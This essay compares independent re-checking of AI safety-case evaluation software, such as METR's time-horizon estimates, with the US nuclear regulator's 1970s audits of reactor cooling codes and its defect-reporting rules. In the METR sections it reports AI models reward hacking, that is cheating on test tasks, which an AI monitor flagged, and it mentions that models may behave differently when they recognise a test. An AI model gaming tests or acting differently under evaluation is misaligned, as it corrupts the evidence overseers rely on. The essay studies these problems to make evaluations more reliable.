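# Independent re-derivation of the evaluation software behind AI safety cases

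## Safety cases, evaluation software and ways of checking them

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release and cite the results as evidence that the models are safe. Software sets the model tasks, marks its attempts and turns the marks into an overall score. This software can contain mistakes, and the company that wrote it usually wants a favourable result. One way to check is independent re-derivation, in which someone outside the company rebuilds the software from its specification, or recalculates the score from the raw data, and compares the result with the company's.

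The figures matter because companies use them in safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. It contains objectives (for instance, that the risk is below some level), an argument that the system meets them, evidence for the argument and the conditions under which all this holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system is considered unsafe until the argument is convincing. Typically the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or a regulator decides.

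Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who write from a safety-engineering perspective, think AI safety cases start too late. An aerospace engineer builds the case from the first design decisions to decommissioning, whereas AI safety cases mostly argue at release that testing has found nothing dangerous. If they are right, an AI safety case depends far more on its test results than an aircraft's does.

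### One score and the software behind it

Many current AI safety arguments take the form "the model cannot do X". In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how to make this argument for cyberattacks. They start with a scenario in which a person with no technical training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Nobody can test that directly, so they substitute "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. They then set a threshold equal to the score of a slightly more skilled attacker. If the model scores below it, the result supports the claim, provided that the exercises resemble real attacks and that the testers drew out the model's best performance.

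For example, in November 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, assessed OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It concluded that neither this model nor those OpenAI was likely to build in the following six months would speed up AI research tenfold or keep themselves running without human help. This conclusion relied heavily on the model's 50% time horizon. That is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimated it at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR is an outside evaluator, but a developer's own score goes through the same steps.

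The evaluation begins with a task set, here 170 tasks, mostly in programming, cybersecurity and AI research. Some tasks require tools that the model lacks or have ambiguous instructions, so the model fails for reasons unrelated to its ability. METR found seven such tasks by reading failed attempts, and without them the horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure highly biased because it had looked only at failures. The human completion times can also be wrong. For the enlarged suite released in January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer choosing its own tasks also has a commercial reason to pick ones that its model does badly on.

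The next component is the harness, the program that presents each task, gives the model tools and records what it does. A poor harness makes a capable model look incapable. When METR replaced its usual harness with OpenAI's own Codex harness, the estimated horizon dropped below an hour, although the two sets of tasks were not quite identical. The model itself can also be faulty. About a week into the work, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the version under test, and METR collected its main results after that warning.

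A grader, which may be a test script, a person or another AI model, then decides whether each attempt succeeded. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used language models to mark answers against experts' rubrics and has calibrated them against human marks. Graders make marking errors, but a model can also exploit a bug in the test or use a forbidden shortcut to pass a task without solving it. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, an AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14.

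Someone must decide how to treat those 14, and that decision affects the result, as does the choice of which tasks to exclude. METR counted them as failures. Counting them as successes would have given a horizon of about 3 hours 50 minutes, or about 5 hours 15 minutes if METR had also dropped the seven faulty tasks. For a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of cheating changed the estimate more than twentyfold. METR (2026) got 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those attempts discarded, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success.

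The statistical analysis turns passes and failures into a horizon. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the formula. If a task takes a human time $t$, the model's chance of completing it is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The fitting program should choose the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Until 3 March 2026, it subtracted a penalty, $\beta^2$, from the quantity it was maximising. This is a common technique called regularisation, and here it flattened every curve. The horizons of the strongest models lie near the long end of the suite, where few tasks constrain the curve, and a flatter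 curve there reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR called the penalty a mistake. Removing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Many other defensible choices at this step also change the answer. Fitting other reasonable curves changed the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, by a factor of about 1.5. In one experiment, METR replaced all of that model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with passes. This improved the model's record but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted curve shallower. NIST, the US standards agency, has studied the same step with 22 language models and three benchmarks. Its results favour explicit statistical models over simpler averaging, partly because such models quantify uncertainty more efficiently.

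Last, the evaluator compares the figure with a threshold to reach a verdict. METR projected the horizon forward at the growth rates of earlier OpenAI models, took a pessimistic percentile and arrived at 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It then argued that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would fall short of the dangerous level of capability, because speeding up research tenfold would require almost complete automation of engineering, and models do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. An evaluator can go wrong at this step by setting the threshold too high or by misjudging what people can do without the model. METR also relied on confidential information from OpenAI to support the 20-hour bound, so an outsider could not fully reconstruct it.

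These steps have no settled standard. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice inviting comments on draft guidance, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's three stages as defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

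### Four grades of checking

A checker can rely on more or less of the vendor's work. The vendor is the company that makes the product and submits the results, which in AI is the developer. We can distinguish four grades of checking: document review, re-run, re-derivation and fresh measurement.

In a document review, the checker reads the argument and the records without recalculating anything. The vendor has to hand over test specifications, marking rubrics, statistical methods and the reasoning behind its thresholds. A good checker can spot a test of general biology that the vendor has offered as a test of weapons skills, or an argument that treats a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But the documents describe the software the vendor meant to write, so the checker can't tell from them whether the code does something else.

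A re-run means executing the vendor's own software again. The checker needs the code, the tasks, the same version of the model with the same settings, and enough computing time. A re-run exposes figures that depended on luck, an unrecorded setting or a copying error. It does not expose a fault in the code, because the same fault occurs again. Anyone who had re-run METR's fitting program in February 2026 would have obtained the same inflated horizons and reported agreement. If the model attempts the tasks again, the figures will not match exactly, because AI models respond differently from one attempt to the next. The checker therefore has to decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a disagreement.

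In re-derivation, the checker writes new software from the specification, the equations or the raw data, without using the vendor's code, and compares the results. The US nuclear regulator does much the same in its audit calculations for reactors. The simplest version refits the curve to the vendor's record of passes and failures, which requires no access to the model. A deeper version marks the stored transcripts again with a new grader, and the deepest rebuilds the harness and runs the model on the tasks. A programmer working only from the formula above would not have added METR's penalty, so the two horizons would have differed.

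Re-derivation misses any error that both parties inherit. If the specification calls for a bad test, two correct programs will produce the same meaningless number. If the recorded human times are wrong, recalculating from them preserves the error. If the specification is vague enough to allow two reasonable curves that differ by a factor of 1.5, the checker may find a discrepancy even though nobody has made a mistake. The vendor therefore has to supply a specification precise enough to program from, and most published descriptions are not.

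In a fresh measurement, the checker measures the same property as the vendor in a different way, using different tasks or human experts instead of an automated test. The vendor need not share its evaluation software, but it must give access to the model, sometimes to a version with fewer safeguards. This is the only grade that can show in practice that the vendor's test measured the wrong thing, or that its harness made the model look less capable than it was. It is poor at locating errors, because when the two results differ, either method might be at fault, or both might be right about slightly different properties. Agreement can also mislead, for instance when the model recognises both tests as tests and behaves differently as a result. The checker still takes a good deal on trust. METR, for example, listed assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, including that nobody had artificially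 suppressed the relevant capabilities.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, classifies outside assessments by purpose. Confirmatory assessments check whether the developer applied its own method correctly and reasoned soundly from the results. They include methodology review and holistic review, which are both forms of document review, and replication testing, which the Forum describes as re-executing key evaluations. Robustness assessments, which include fresh measurement, apply a different method. A further category, supplementation, covers outsiders who lend expertise to the developer's own tests.

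This scheme has no separate name for re-derivation. It is confirmatory, since the checker keeps to the developer's method, but unlike replication testing it requires independent code. The Forum notes that implementation errors may surface when outsiders follow the documented procedures, but a developer that promised "replication" could keep that promise by having the existing code re-run. Even that promise is not standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 25% on replication by third parties because the framework contained no explicit commitment to have evaluations replicated.

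Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use another scale. Their four AI Assurance Levels rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. The lowest level corresponds to the best current practice. At the highest, which they consider not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. However, an auditor with full access might still not recompute any results.

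### Three questions that are often run together

When a company announces that outsiders have verified a safety result, it could mean they checked whether the software calculated the result correctly, whether the test measures the property named in the claim, or whether the safety argument follows from the result. Outsiders can check the calculation through re-runs and re-derivation. Checking whether the test measures the right property takes fresh measurement and expert readers, and checking the argument takes document review.

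Goemans and colleagues' template uses independent review or secondary analysis to guard against errors in carrying out the evaluation, and a separate claim to cover the possibility that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. They also decline to put a number on the overall risk because, they say, nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to such a number. AISI, writing before February 2025, likewise warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone and judged the science too young to certify a system as safe, concerns that correct calculations would not resolve.

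Re-deriving the time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol would have done almost nothing to test METR's safety claim that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. METR calculated horizons of 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours from the same attempts. All three calculations may be correct, but METR regarded none of the results as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It based its safety claim on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend.

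The calculation mattered more for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR judged that even a horizon of 5 hours 15 minutes was far from concerning, which seems fair as a description of that model. But the six-month projection, 13 hours 25 minutes, was closer to the 20 hours for which METR had argued that the risk was low. Starting from 5 hours 15 minutes would raise the projection to about 26 hours, by simple proportion. This estimate is crude because the growth rate would change too, but it suggests that an error in the software could alter a decision based on the projection. The Frontier Model Forum reports that assessors who replicate tests already tend to concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

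The policy question is whether a regulator should go beyond existing AI audit laws and require re-derivation, and if so for which results. The regulator could require it for every figure in a safety case, or only for figures where a plausible error would change the release decision.

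## Reactor cooling codes: what recalculation found in the 1970s

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long experience of deciding how much of a company's safety calculation to repeat. In the 1970s its staff checked emergency core cooling codes, the programs that predict what happens to a reactor's fuel if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. Nobody can test this on a working power station, so the licence depends on the calculation.

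Reactor fuel consists of uranium pellets stacked inside thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. After a pipe break, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the pellets. The water flashes to steam and rushes out, and the cladding gets hotter until emergency pumps and pressurised tanks can refill the vessel from below. Hot zirconium also reacts with steam, releasing heat that speeds up the reaction. The code calculates the heating and cooling over time to find the highest temperature that any part of the cladding reaches. US rules limit this peak cladding temperature to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). They also limit cladding oxidation and hydrogen production, and require the core to keep a shape that water can cool.

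The calculation is split among several programs. In Westinghouse's set, SATAN VI calculated how the water escaped, COCO calculated the pressure in the containment building, and LOCTA IV calculated how the hottest fuel rod heated up. The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005) calls such a set, together with its assumptions, input values and procedures, an evaluation model. Appendix K of the rules prescribes some of the methods, several of them deliberately pessimistic.

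The result constrains the plant through a number called the peaking factor,

$$F_Q = \frac{\text{power at the hottest point in the fuel}}{\text{average power in the fuel}}$$

The company runs the code with an assumed value of $F_Q$. If the predicted temperature stays below 2,200°F, that value becomes the plant's operating limit. If the predicted temperature is too high, the operator has to accept a lower limit and spread the power more evenly, or run the reactor at lower power. A mistake in the code can therefore set a plant's limit too high.

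### The LOCTA error

On 23 March 1978 Westinghouse told the NRC that it had found a mistake in LOCTA, which had been counting only half the heat from the reaction between zirconium and steam at the cladding surfaces.

The NRC staff's *Report on Nuclear Industry Quality Assurance Procedures for Safety Analysis Computer Code* (NUREG-0653), by Sheron and Rosztoczy, traces the discovery to Framatome, a French company that used the code under licence. Framatome was studying a fuel rod in which one pellet was more enriched than its neighbours. The cladding around that pellet should have reacted noticeably faster, but the code calculated less reaction than the engineers expected. They worked out a heat balance and concluded that the calculation of the reaction was wrong. Westinghouse confirmed the error ten days after first hearing of it. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor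 Regulation* gives a different chronology, in which a licensee informed Westinghouse on 21 March, and adds that SATAN VI contained the same error.

Framatome had been running Westinghouse's software, which would ordinarily reproduce Westinghouse's mistakes. Framatome found this error because it used an unusual input, its engineers knew roughly what the answer should look like, and they then did a calculation that did not depend on the code. Comparing LOCTA with SATAN VI would not have helped, since both were wrong in the same way.

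The error was about four years old. New cooling rules had come into force in 1974, and Westinghouse thought the rush to get a model approved had probably caused the error. The NRC had approved the model with the error in it.

Correcting every plant's analysis would take time, so the NRC imposed interim penalties. Two preliminary calculations by Westinghouse put the effect of the error at 0.14 to 0.17 on the peaking factor. The staff rounded this up to 0.20 and subtracted it from the limit of each plant that did not yet have a corrected analysis. They then gave a credit to plants whose predicted temperature had been well below 2,200°F. Turkey Point 4 in Florida, where the old prediction was 2,195°F, received no such credit, and its limit fell from 2.05 to 1.91 even with small credits for other items. At Point Beach 1 in Wisconsin, the old prediction was 2,025°F. The credit for that margin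 was 0.16, other credits offset the rest of the penalty, and the limit stayed at 2.32.

Westinghouse had proposed three changes to the model, applicable to all plants, that would have offset the error by assuming better heat transfer. The staff refused two and allowed 70% of the benefit of the third, but only to plants that had submitted their own calculation. They were more willing to accept plant-specific corrections, such as the effect of paint on the containment walls or the actual number of plugged tubes in a steam generator.

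The NRC telephoned operators with the new limits on 3 April and issued formal orders at the end of the month. The order to the owner of Point Beach required a corrected analysis "as soon as possible", even though the plant's limit had not changed (Schwencer, 1978). NRC records show one corrected analysis dated 13 April 1978 and another dated 1 March 1979, which NRC staff accepted as satisfying an order of 27 April 1978.

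The staff saw no immediate danger. Most plants ran well below their permitted peaking factor, and new experiments indicated that the method prescribed in Appendix K appreciably overestimated the reaction heat. According to Sheron and Rosztoczy, companies usually paired the correction of an error with a request to remove some other pessimistic assumption that the rules did not require, which left the operating limits unchanged. The deliberate pessimism had compensated for the errors, but a regulator relying on a safety margin needs to know how large it is, and from 1974 to 1978 the NRC had the wrong figure for many plants.

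### Five companies and their errors

Victor Gilinsky, one of the NRC's commissioners, asked for a detailed investigation of the cause. The staff widened it to the four main reactor vendors (Westinghouse, General Electric, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering) and Exxon Nuclear, which supplied replacement fuel. Between August and November 1978 they visited all five, read the files on selected codes and asked how earlier errors had arisen. The work took less than one person-year. The report came out about a year late because the accident at Three Mile Island took up its authors' time.

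Of the five companies, all but Exxon Nuclear had reported errors in their emergency cooling codes since 1974. Sheron and Rosztoczy distinguish an error, where the code does something its developers did not intend, from a model discrepancy, where the code works as intended but an experiment contradicts it. They examined the following examples.

| Company | Fault | Type | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
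| Babcock & Wilcox | Analysis missed the worst small pipe break | Error | Incomplete study of how break size relates to area |
| Babcock & Wilcox | Wrong sign in the gravity term of the CRAFT 2 code | Error | No line-by-line check during development |
| Babcock & Wilcox | Steam-line break looked worse with a new code | Error | Code considered conservative, by an unknown amount |
| General Electric | Faulty logic for venting vapour during refilling | Error | No detailed design review |
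| General Electric | Wrong pressure drop across the core | Discrepancy | Inadequate comparison with data |
| General Electric | Wrong system pressure during refilling | Error | Reviews of single codes, never of the whole method |
| General Electric | REDY code contradicted by tests at the Peach Bottom plant | Discrepancy | Inadequate comparison with data |
| Westinghouse | Half the zirconium reaction heat missing | Error | Insufficient review during development |
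| Westinghouse | Wrong water temperature in the top of the vessel | Discrepancy | Inadequate comparison with data |
| Westinghouse | Flow through a safety valve left out of total steam flow | Error | Incomplete check of the input cards |
| Combustion Engineering | Numerous programming errors | Error | No line-by-line check during development |

The selection is not a full count, so the proportions mean little. Better checking of code against equations could have caught the wrong sign or the missing half of the reaction heat, but not the three discrepancies. Someone who faithfully reprogrammed Westinghouse's equations would also have reproduced the company's assumption about the water at the top of the vessel, which Westinghouse later disproved with scale tests and plant measurements. General Electric's pressure mistake is different because each program may have been correct while the company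 combined them wrongly.

Most of the reported errors, like the one in LOCTA, dated from the hurried period around 1974. The companies had improved their procedures since then, but checking was still limited. The engineer who wrote a code also did most of the testing. A second person then had to verify it, almost always by reviewing documents rather than doing calculations. At General Electric, a review committee typically spent less than 20 minutes on a code and relied largely on what the responsible engineer told it. Sheron and Rosztoczy explain that nobody did more because a reviewer would need well over a year of full-time work to understand one of these codes as well as its developer, and the companies thought that too expensive.

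The companies nevertheless believed that their own reviews and testing caught 95% or more of all errors. None had kept statistics, so they based the estimate on experience and memory. The inspectors found notes on some corrections in the files, but nothing that corroborated the figure. Even good records could have only partly confirmed it, because the total includes errors that nobody has found yet.

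Errors missed at first were usually found by accident, when a user inside or outside the company noticed a strange result or a test disagreed with the prediction. Occasionally a company audited its own code. Comparing codes also helped: Westinghouse found the missing safety valve flow when its LOFTRAN code disagreed with a similar calculation on a different code. But General Electric's experience with REDY suggests that such comparisons can also give false reassurance. The company's own review committee concluded in 1975 that REDY was unsuitable for licensing work. In 1976 the company compared it with a Scandinavian code called RAMONA and decided, based on the results, to keep using it. The Peach Bottom tests of April 1977 then showed significant errors.

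### What an audit calculation can detect

The NRC also ran audit calculations, in which its own staff or contractors analysed the same accident as the company, using software they had developed separately. They usually did this when a vendor submitted a new or substantially modified code, or when a plant's design had changed in an important way. Other branches of the NRC could also ask for a calculation on a particular plant.

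The staff set up the vendor's case in the NRC's code, ran it and compared the results with the vendor's. They expected some difference. If it was large, they took it up with the vendor and tried to establish whether it came from a mistake or from a legitimate difference in method. The vendor had to correct any mistake in its model.

This procedure had found errors. In 1974 a calculation with an NRC code called TOODEE showed that a vendor had started its analysis with an inappropriate thickness of oxide on the cladding. The starting thickness matters because existing oxide slows further reaction. The calculation also exposed an error in the heat transfer coefficients. In 1975 the staff were reviewing another vendor's code for accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down. They suspected from reading its equations that missing terms were distorting the results, and a run with the RELAP3B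 code confirmed it.

Small errors are another matter. Write $D$ for the difference between the vendor's peak temperature and the NRC's. It has two parts,

$$D = (m_v - m_n) + (e_v - e_n)$$

where $m_v$ and $m_n$ are the effects of the vendor's and the NRC's modelling choices, and $e_v$ and $e_n$ are the effects of their mistakes. The staff could see only $D$. Suppose that two sound codes commonly differ by 150°F because they treat steam flow differently. A mistake worth 20°F then disappears into the normal disagreement, and it may even bring the two answers closer together. Sheron and Rosztoczy accordingly expected audit calculations to discover only large errors.

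Comparison with experiments can also miss coding errors. Under the Standard Problem programme, American companies and foreign participants used their codes to predict selected tests at facilities such as Semiscale and LOFT, then compared the predictions with the measurements. The NRC's *Item B-20* attributes the work partly to errors that most vendors had found when auditing their own emergency cooling codes. These errors significantly affected the predictions of models that the NRC had already approved. The programme could reveal that a model was wrong about the physics, which reprogramming the model could not. But the uncertainty in cladding temperature was a few hundred degrees, and a coding error with a smaller effect would most likely have gone unnoticed. In 2011 the NRC staff stopped pursuing the item as a generic issue because they classed it as a licensing matter, not a safety one.

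Point Beach received a credit of 0.16 on the peaking factor for its margin of 175°F. At that rate, the LOCTA error of 0.14 to 0.17 corresponds to roughly 150 to 190°F. The conversion is crude, since the relation varies from plant to plant, but it puts the error within the uncertainty of a comparison with experiments. The code could therefore have passed such a comparison despite a mistake serious enough to produce orders to many power stations.

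Framatome had an easier task because a heat balance leaves little room for modelling choices. Energy is conserved, so an error of a factor of two is easy to notice. Sheron and Rosztoczy also thought that alternative calculations or hand calculations were probably the best way to look for small errors. The closer a checker stays to the vendor's own equations, the smaller the mistakes they can find, but they also accept any errors in those equations. An audit calculation uses different methods to model a whole accident, so it is a loose form of re-derivation and shares some of the strengths and weaknesses of a fresh measurement.

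The same reasoning applies to AI evaluations. A second team that tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with its own tasks would have had little chance of noticing the mistaken penalty in METR's fitting program, because the penalty's effect was small compared with the uncertainty in the time horizon.

### Re-deriving STRIKIN-II

Combustion Engineering tried a closer check on STRIKIN-II, its code for calculating peak cladding temperature and oxidation, which nobody had ever reviewed thoroughly. In late 1975 and 1976 the company gave the job to two fairly new engineers, partly so that they would learn the code. They essentially re-derived its physical equations, worked through its logic and compared their work with the program.

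The reviewers found a number of errors, but all except one had a negligible effect on the peak cladding temperature. The review took about two person-years, which is consistent with the estimate that a reviewer needs more than a year to learn such a code. The company then reviewed a second code, CEFLASH, in the same way and found no errors.

The two reviews thus found one error of any consequence, and the STRIKIN-II review alone took more than twice the effort that the NRC spent on inspecting all five companies. This is a single company's account of two codes, so it cannot supply a general rate. The clean result for CEFLASH does not prove that the code was correct, since the reviewers may have missed something. Still, the STRIKIN-II review found errors that had gone unnoticed during both the original development and the NRC's approval, and found them before they appeared in someone else's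 results.

When asked, Combustion Engineering said it had looked for errors in its licensing code because one that surfaced unexpectedly later would be disruptive. It added that it would probably not have done so if the NRC attached less importance to small errors. The NRC had not ordered a re-derivation, but its treatment of errors gave the company enough reason to do one.

Not every company searched thoroughly for more errors after one came to light. Babcock & Wilcox did not review CRAFT 2 thoroughly after finding its errors, and General Electric did not search for further logic errors after the one in its refilling code. After LOCTA failed, Westinghouse went through the whole faulty subroutine and made other changes, which moved the calculated peak temperature by another 24°F.

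The two engineers at Combustion Engineering were independent of the code's author but not of the company. This probably mattered little for finding programming mistakes, since the company wanted them found. An outsider would have more reason to question a favourable assumption, but would need access to the vendor's code and records. The NRC inspectors found that none of the five companies could produce an index of its own files.

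### Why vendors may not rely on the regulator

Sheron and Rosztoczy called audit calculations a necessary independent check that had uncovered errors and increased confidence in the vendors' models. But they insisted that "under no circumstances" should anyone rely on these calculations as independent verification of a vendor's analysis, which the quality assurance rules required the vendor to provide itself.

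Some vendors told the inspectors that the NRC was already checking their calculations independently. Most of the companies did not count comparisons with new experiments as part of their verification work, on the grounds that the NRC had approved the models. Babcock & Wilcox's procedures even waived verification for a code that the company considered consistent with NRC regulations. If the company relies on the regulator's check, and the regulator samples only some results to look for large errors, nobody is responsible for finding small ones.

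They therefore recommended that vendors be reminded that they are fully responsible for their calculations, and that code descriptions come with a sworn statement of correctness, as licence applications already did. They also recommended that the NRC set up quality assurance for its own audit calculations, since $e_n$ in the equation above need not be zero.

The staff did not recommend making independent re-derivation compulsory for every code, though they strongly encouraged independent calculation where it was feasible. They concluded that the industry's procedures were "basically sound", although they had found failures to follow procedure at all five companies. They accepted a document review by a second person, provided that someone, possibly the developer, had also done alternative calculations or tests. They suggested a firmer rule only for codes obtained from outside developers who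 were not working under an approved quality programme. For those codes, they said, the NRC should consider requiring independent verification that went beyond reading. This was a mild response, given that four companies had reported errors in approved models. The staff may have thought that newer procedures had already dealt with the problems of 1974, but the evidence for that was partly the vendors' own estimate of 95%.

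### Code reviews and confirmatory analysis today

In its 2005 review plan, the NRC asks for much of what was missing in 1978. A vendor has to submit a theory manual that sets out the equations, their numerical solution and their limits, in enough detail for a qualified engineer to follow without consulting the author. The vendor must also compare the code with experiments on single phenomena and on whole systems, and with exact mathematical solutions where these exist. The comparison has to cover all the important measured quantities, because two mistakes can cancel and produce a good prediction of one quantity. The vendor must normally run all these tests on the frozen version it submits, since even a small later change can affect results in unexpected places.

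NRC specialists then check whether the documents are complete and consistent, and whether the equations suit the accident in question. This is mostly document review, but a manual of this quality would give an outsider much of what they need to re-derive the code.

The NRC still runs its own calculations, now usually called confirmatory analysis. *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models* (Dennis, Campbell and Helton, 2018) describes a project that used MELCOR, a code that simulates severe accidents, to examine assumptions in the NRC's own risk models rather than to check a vendor's code. Those models had largely adopted the industry's assumptions about how much equipment must work to prevent core damage, and the assumptions differed between similar plants. For one group of accidents, the staff planned to vary the inputs and modelling choices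 within reason and measure how much the results changed. This addresses the difficulty with the 1970s comparisons, because a checker who has measured the normal spread can better judge which discrepancies are large enough to take seriously.

Licensing reforms are now changing the conditions for such work. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months and to set fixed deadlines for its decisions, including 18 months for an application to build and operate a reactor, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The order itself, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, also requires staff cuts but allows some functions to grow, including new reactor licensing. In April 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a rule that would let its reviewers use design information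 from reactors that the Departments of Energy or War had already demonstrated. Much of the programme is unfinished, and the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, has conceded that some final rules will miss the 18-month target, Power Magazine reports.

The effect on confirmatory analysis is uncertain. Separate calculations need specialists and time, and staff cuts and fixed deadlines could reduce both. Reviewers who can use another department's findings may also see less reason to do their own calculations, though data from working demonstration reactors would let them test the codes better. Nieh denies that the NRC is rushing its analysis and says that much of the technical basis has been in preparation for more than a decade. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), which has studied earlier attempts at nuclear reform, warns Congress and the administration not to let the changes damage public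 confidence in the NRC's independent, expert oversight.

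## Reporting known errors: reactor codes and the Boeing 737 MAX alert

Westinghouse confirmed the LOCTA error within ten days of hearing about it and told the NRC, as required for errors in emergency cooling codes. If it had found a mistake in one of its other safety codes, it could often have corrected it without telling anyone. Finding an error does little for safety if the company does not report it. The nuclear industry now has detailed rules for reporting mistakes in safety calculations. Boeing, by contrast, knew in 2017 that a cockpit alert did not work on most of its 737 MAX aircraft, but did not acknowledge this until after a crash in October 2018.

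### What reactor companies could keep to themselves in 1979

The five companies that Sheron and Rosztoczy inspected used 19 codes to calculate pipe-break accidents and about 30 more for other disturbances, such as the sudden shutdown of a turbine. An error in a pipe-break code meant that the plant's calculations no longer complied with the cooling rules, so the company had to report it. The company had to report an error in one of the other codes only if the error created a substantial safety hazard or the corrected result broke one of the plant's operating limits.

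Sheron and Rosztoczy illustrate the gap with a quantity that measures how close the fuel comes to being blanketed in steam, which would make it overheat. Higher values are safer, and the minimum allowed in their example is 1.3. A company calculates 1.5, finds an error, corrects it and gets 1.35. The margin has shrunk by three quarters, but the company need not report anything because 1.35 is still above 1.3. It could even offset a large error with "improvements" elsewhere in the code. The plant's owner has sworn only that the results stay within the limits, so that statement remains true.

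The NRC had received one error report for all the codes for other disturbances, and that error affected only a general study. Sheron and Rosztoczy thought the companies might have found other errors without reporting them. This seems more likely than the codes being nearly free of errors, since the NRC had approved only 13 of them and the companies kept their files in worse order.

Companies could also delay reporting errors. They had 48 hours to notify the NRC of a defect, but the 48 hours began only when they decided that the problem was real and reportable, and they had no deadline for deciding. In the files that the inspectors read, this took between a few days and about nine months. Westinghouse spent about four months confirming its mistake about the water temperature at the top of the vessel, and General Electric spent nine months on another concern. The inspectors found no document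 that justified either delay. If an engineer decided that a concern was not reportable, the company took no further action and recorded no reason.

Sheron and Rosztoczy recommended a time limit on these decisions. As an alternative, they suggested that companies report a concern to the NRC as soon as an employee filed it internally. They also wanted specific criteria for reporting errors in codes other than the cooling codes.

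### Part 21 and its clocks

Part 21 of the NRC's rules, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), sets out the general duty to report defects, which applies to suppliers as well as plant operators. Its definition of a "basic component" includes safety-related design, analysis and consulting services, so a faulty accident calculation can count as a defect just as a faulty pump can.

Under the rule, a deviation is a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase contract or the approved design. It becomes a defect if the company evaluates it and concludes that it could create a substantial safety hazard, meaning a major reduction in the protection of public health and safety.

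The current text of *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, gives a company 60 days from discovery to finish that evaluation. If the company needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report within the same 60 days, describing the problem and giving a completion date. If the evaluation finds a defect, the company must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days. That person then has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report. A company that used all the time available and filed no interim report would notify the NRC about ten weeks after discovery.

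In the written report, the company has to describe the defect and the hazard, list the affected plants it knows of, and explain what it is doing about the problem and what it has told its customers. If a supplier doesn't know enough about each plant to judge the hazard, it has five working days to inform its customers, who must then evaluate the defect themselves. This rule suits software, because the same error can be harmless at one plant and serious at another.

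Companies must keep every evaluation for at least five years, including those that found no defect, and must let the NRC inspect them. An engineer can still decide that a concern is not reportable, but an inspector can read that decision. A director or officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC faces a civil penalty, and wilful violations can be crimes. Anyone outside the rule's scope may report a suspected defect, and the NRC will withhold their name.

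One weakness is that discovery, which starts the 60 days, is defined as the point when the company completes the document that first identifies the deviation, so an engineer who delays writing down a suspicion also delays the deadline. Another weakness is that the company still decides whether the hazard is substantial. A code error that moved a plant's calculated temperature from 1,900°F to 1,960°F, well below the 2,200°F limit, might never qualify.

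### Adding up small errors

For emergency cooling codes, a separate rule catches errors of that size. It is section 50.46, which the Code of Federal Regulations titles *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. The operator has to estimate how much each error or change alters the calculated peak cladding temperature. If the changes are $\Delta T_1, \Delta T_2, \dots, \Delta T_n$, they become significant when

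$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\Delta T_i| > 50\,^{\circ}\mathrm{F}$$

A single error of more than 50°F therefore qualifies, as do several smaller ones that add up to more than 50°F. The vertical bars mean that the operator counts the size of each change, whether it raises or lowers the temperature.

Suppose that a plant's approved analysis predicts 2,050°F and that the operator learns of three mistakes, one after another. The figures are invented.

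| Mistake | Effect of correcting it | Net change so far | Sum under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code assumed too much cooling by steam | +22°F | +22°F | 22°F |
| Wrong pellet density in the input | −19°F | +3°F | 41°F |
| Wrong unit conversion | +14°F | +17°F | 55°F |

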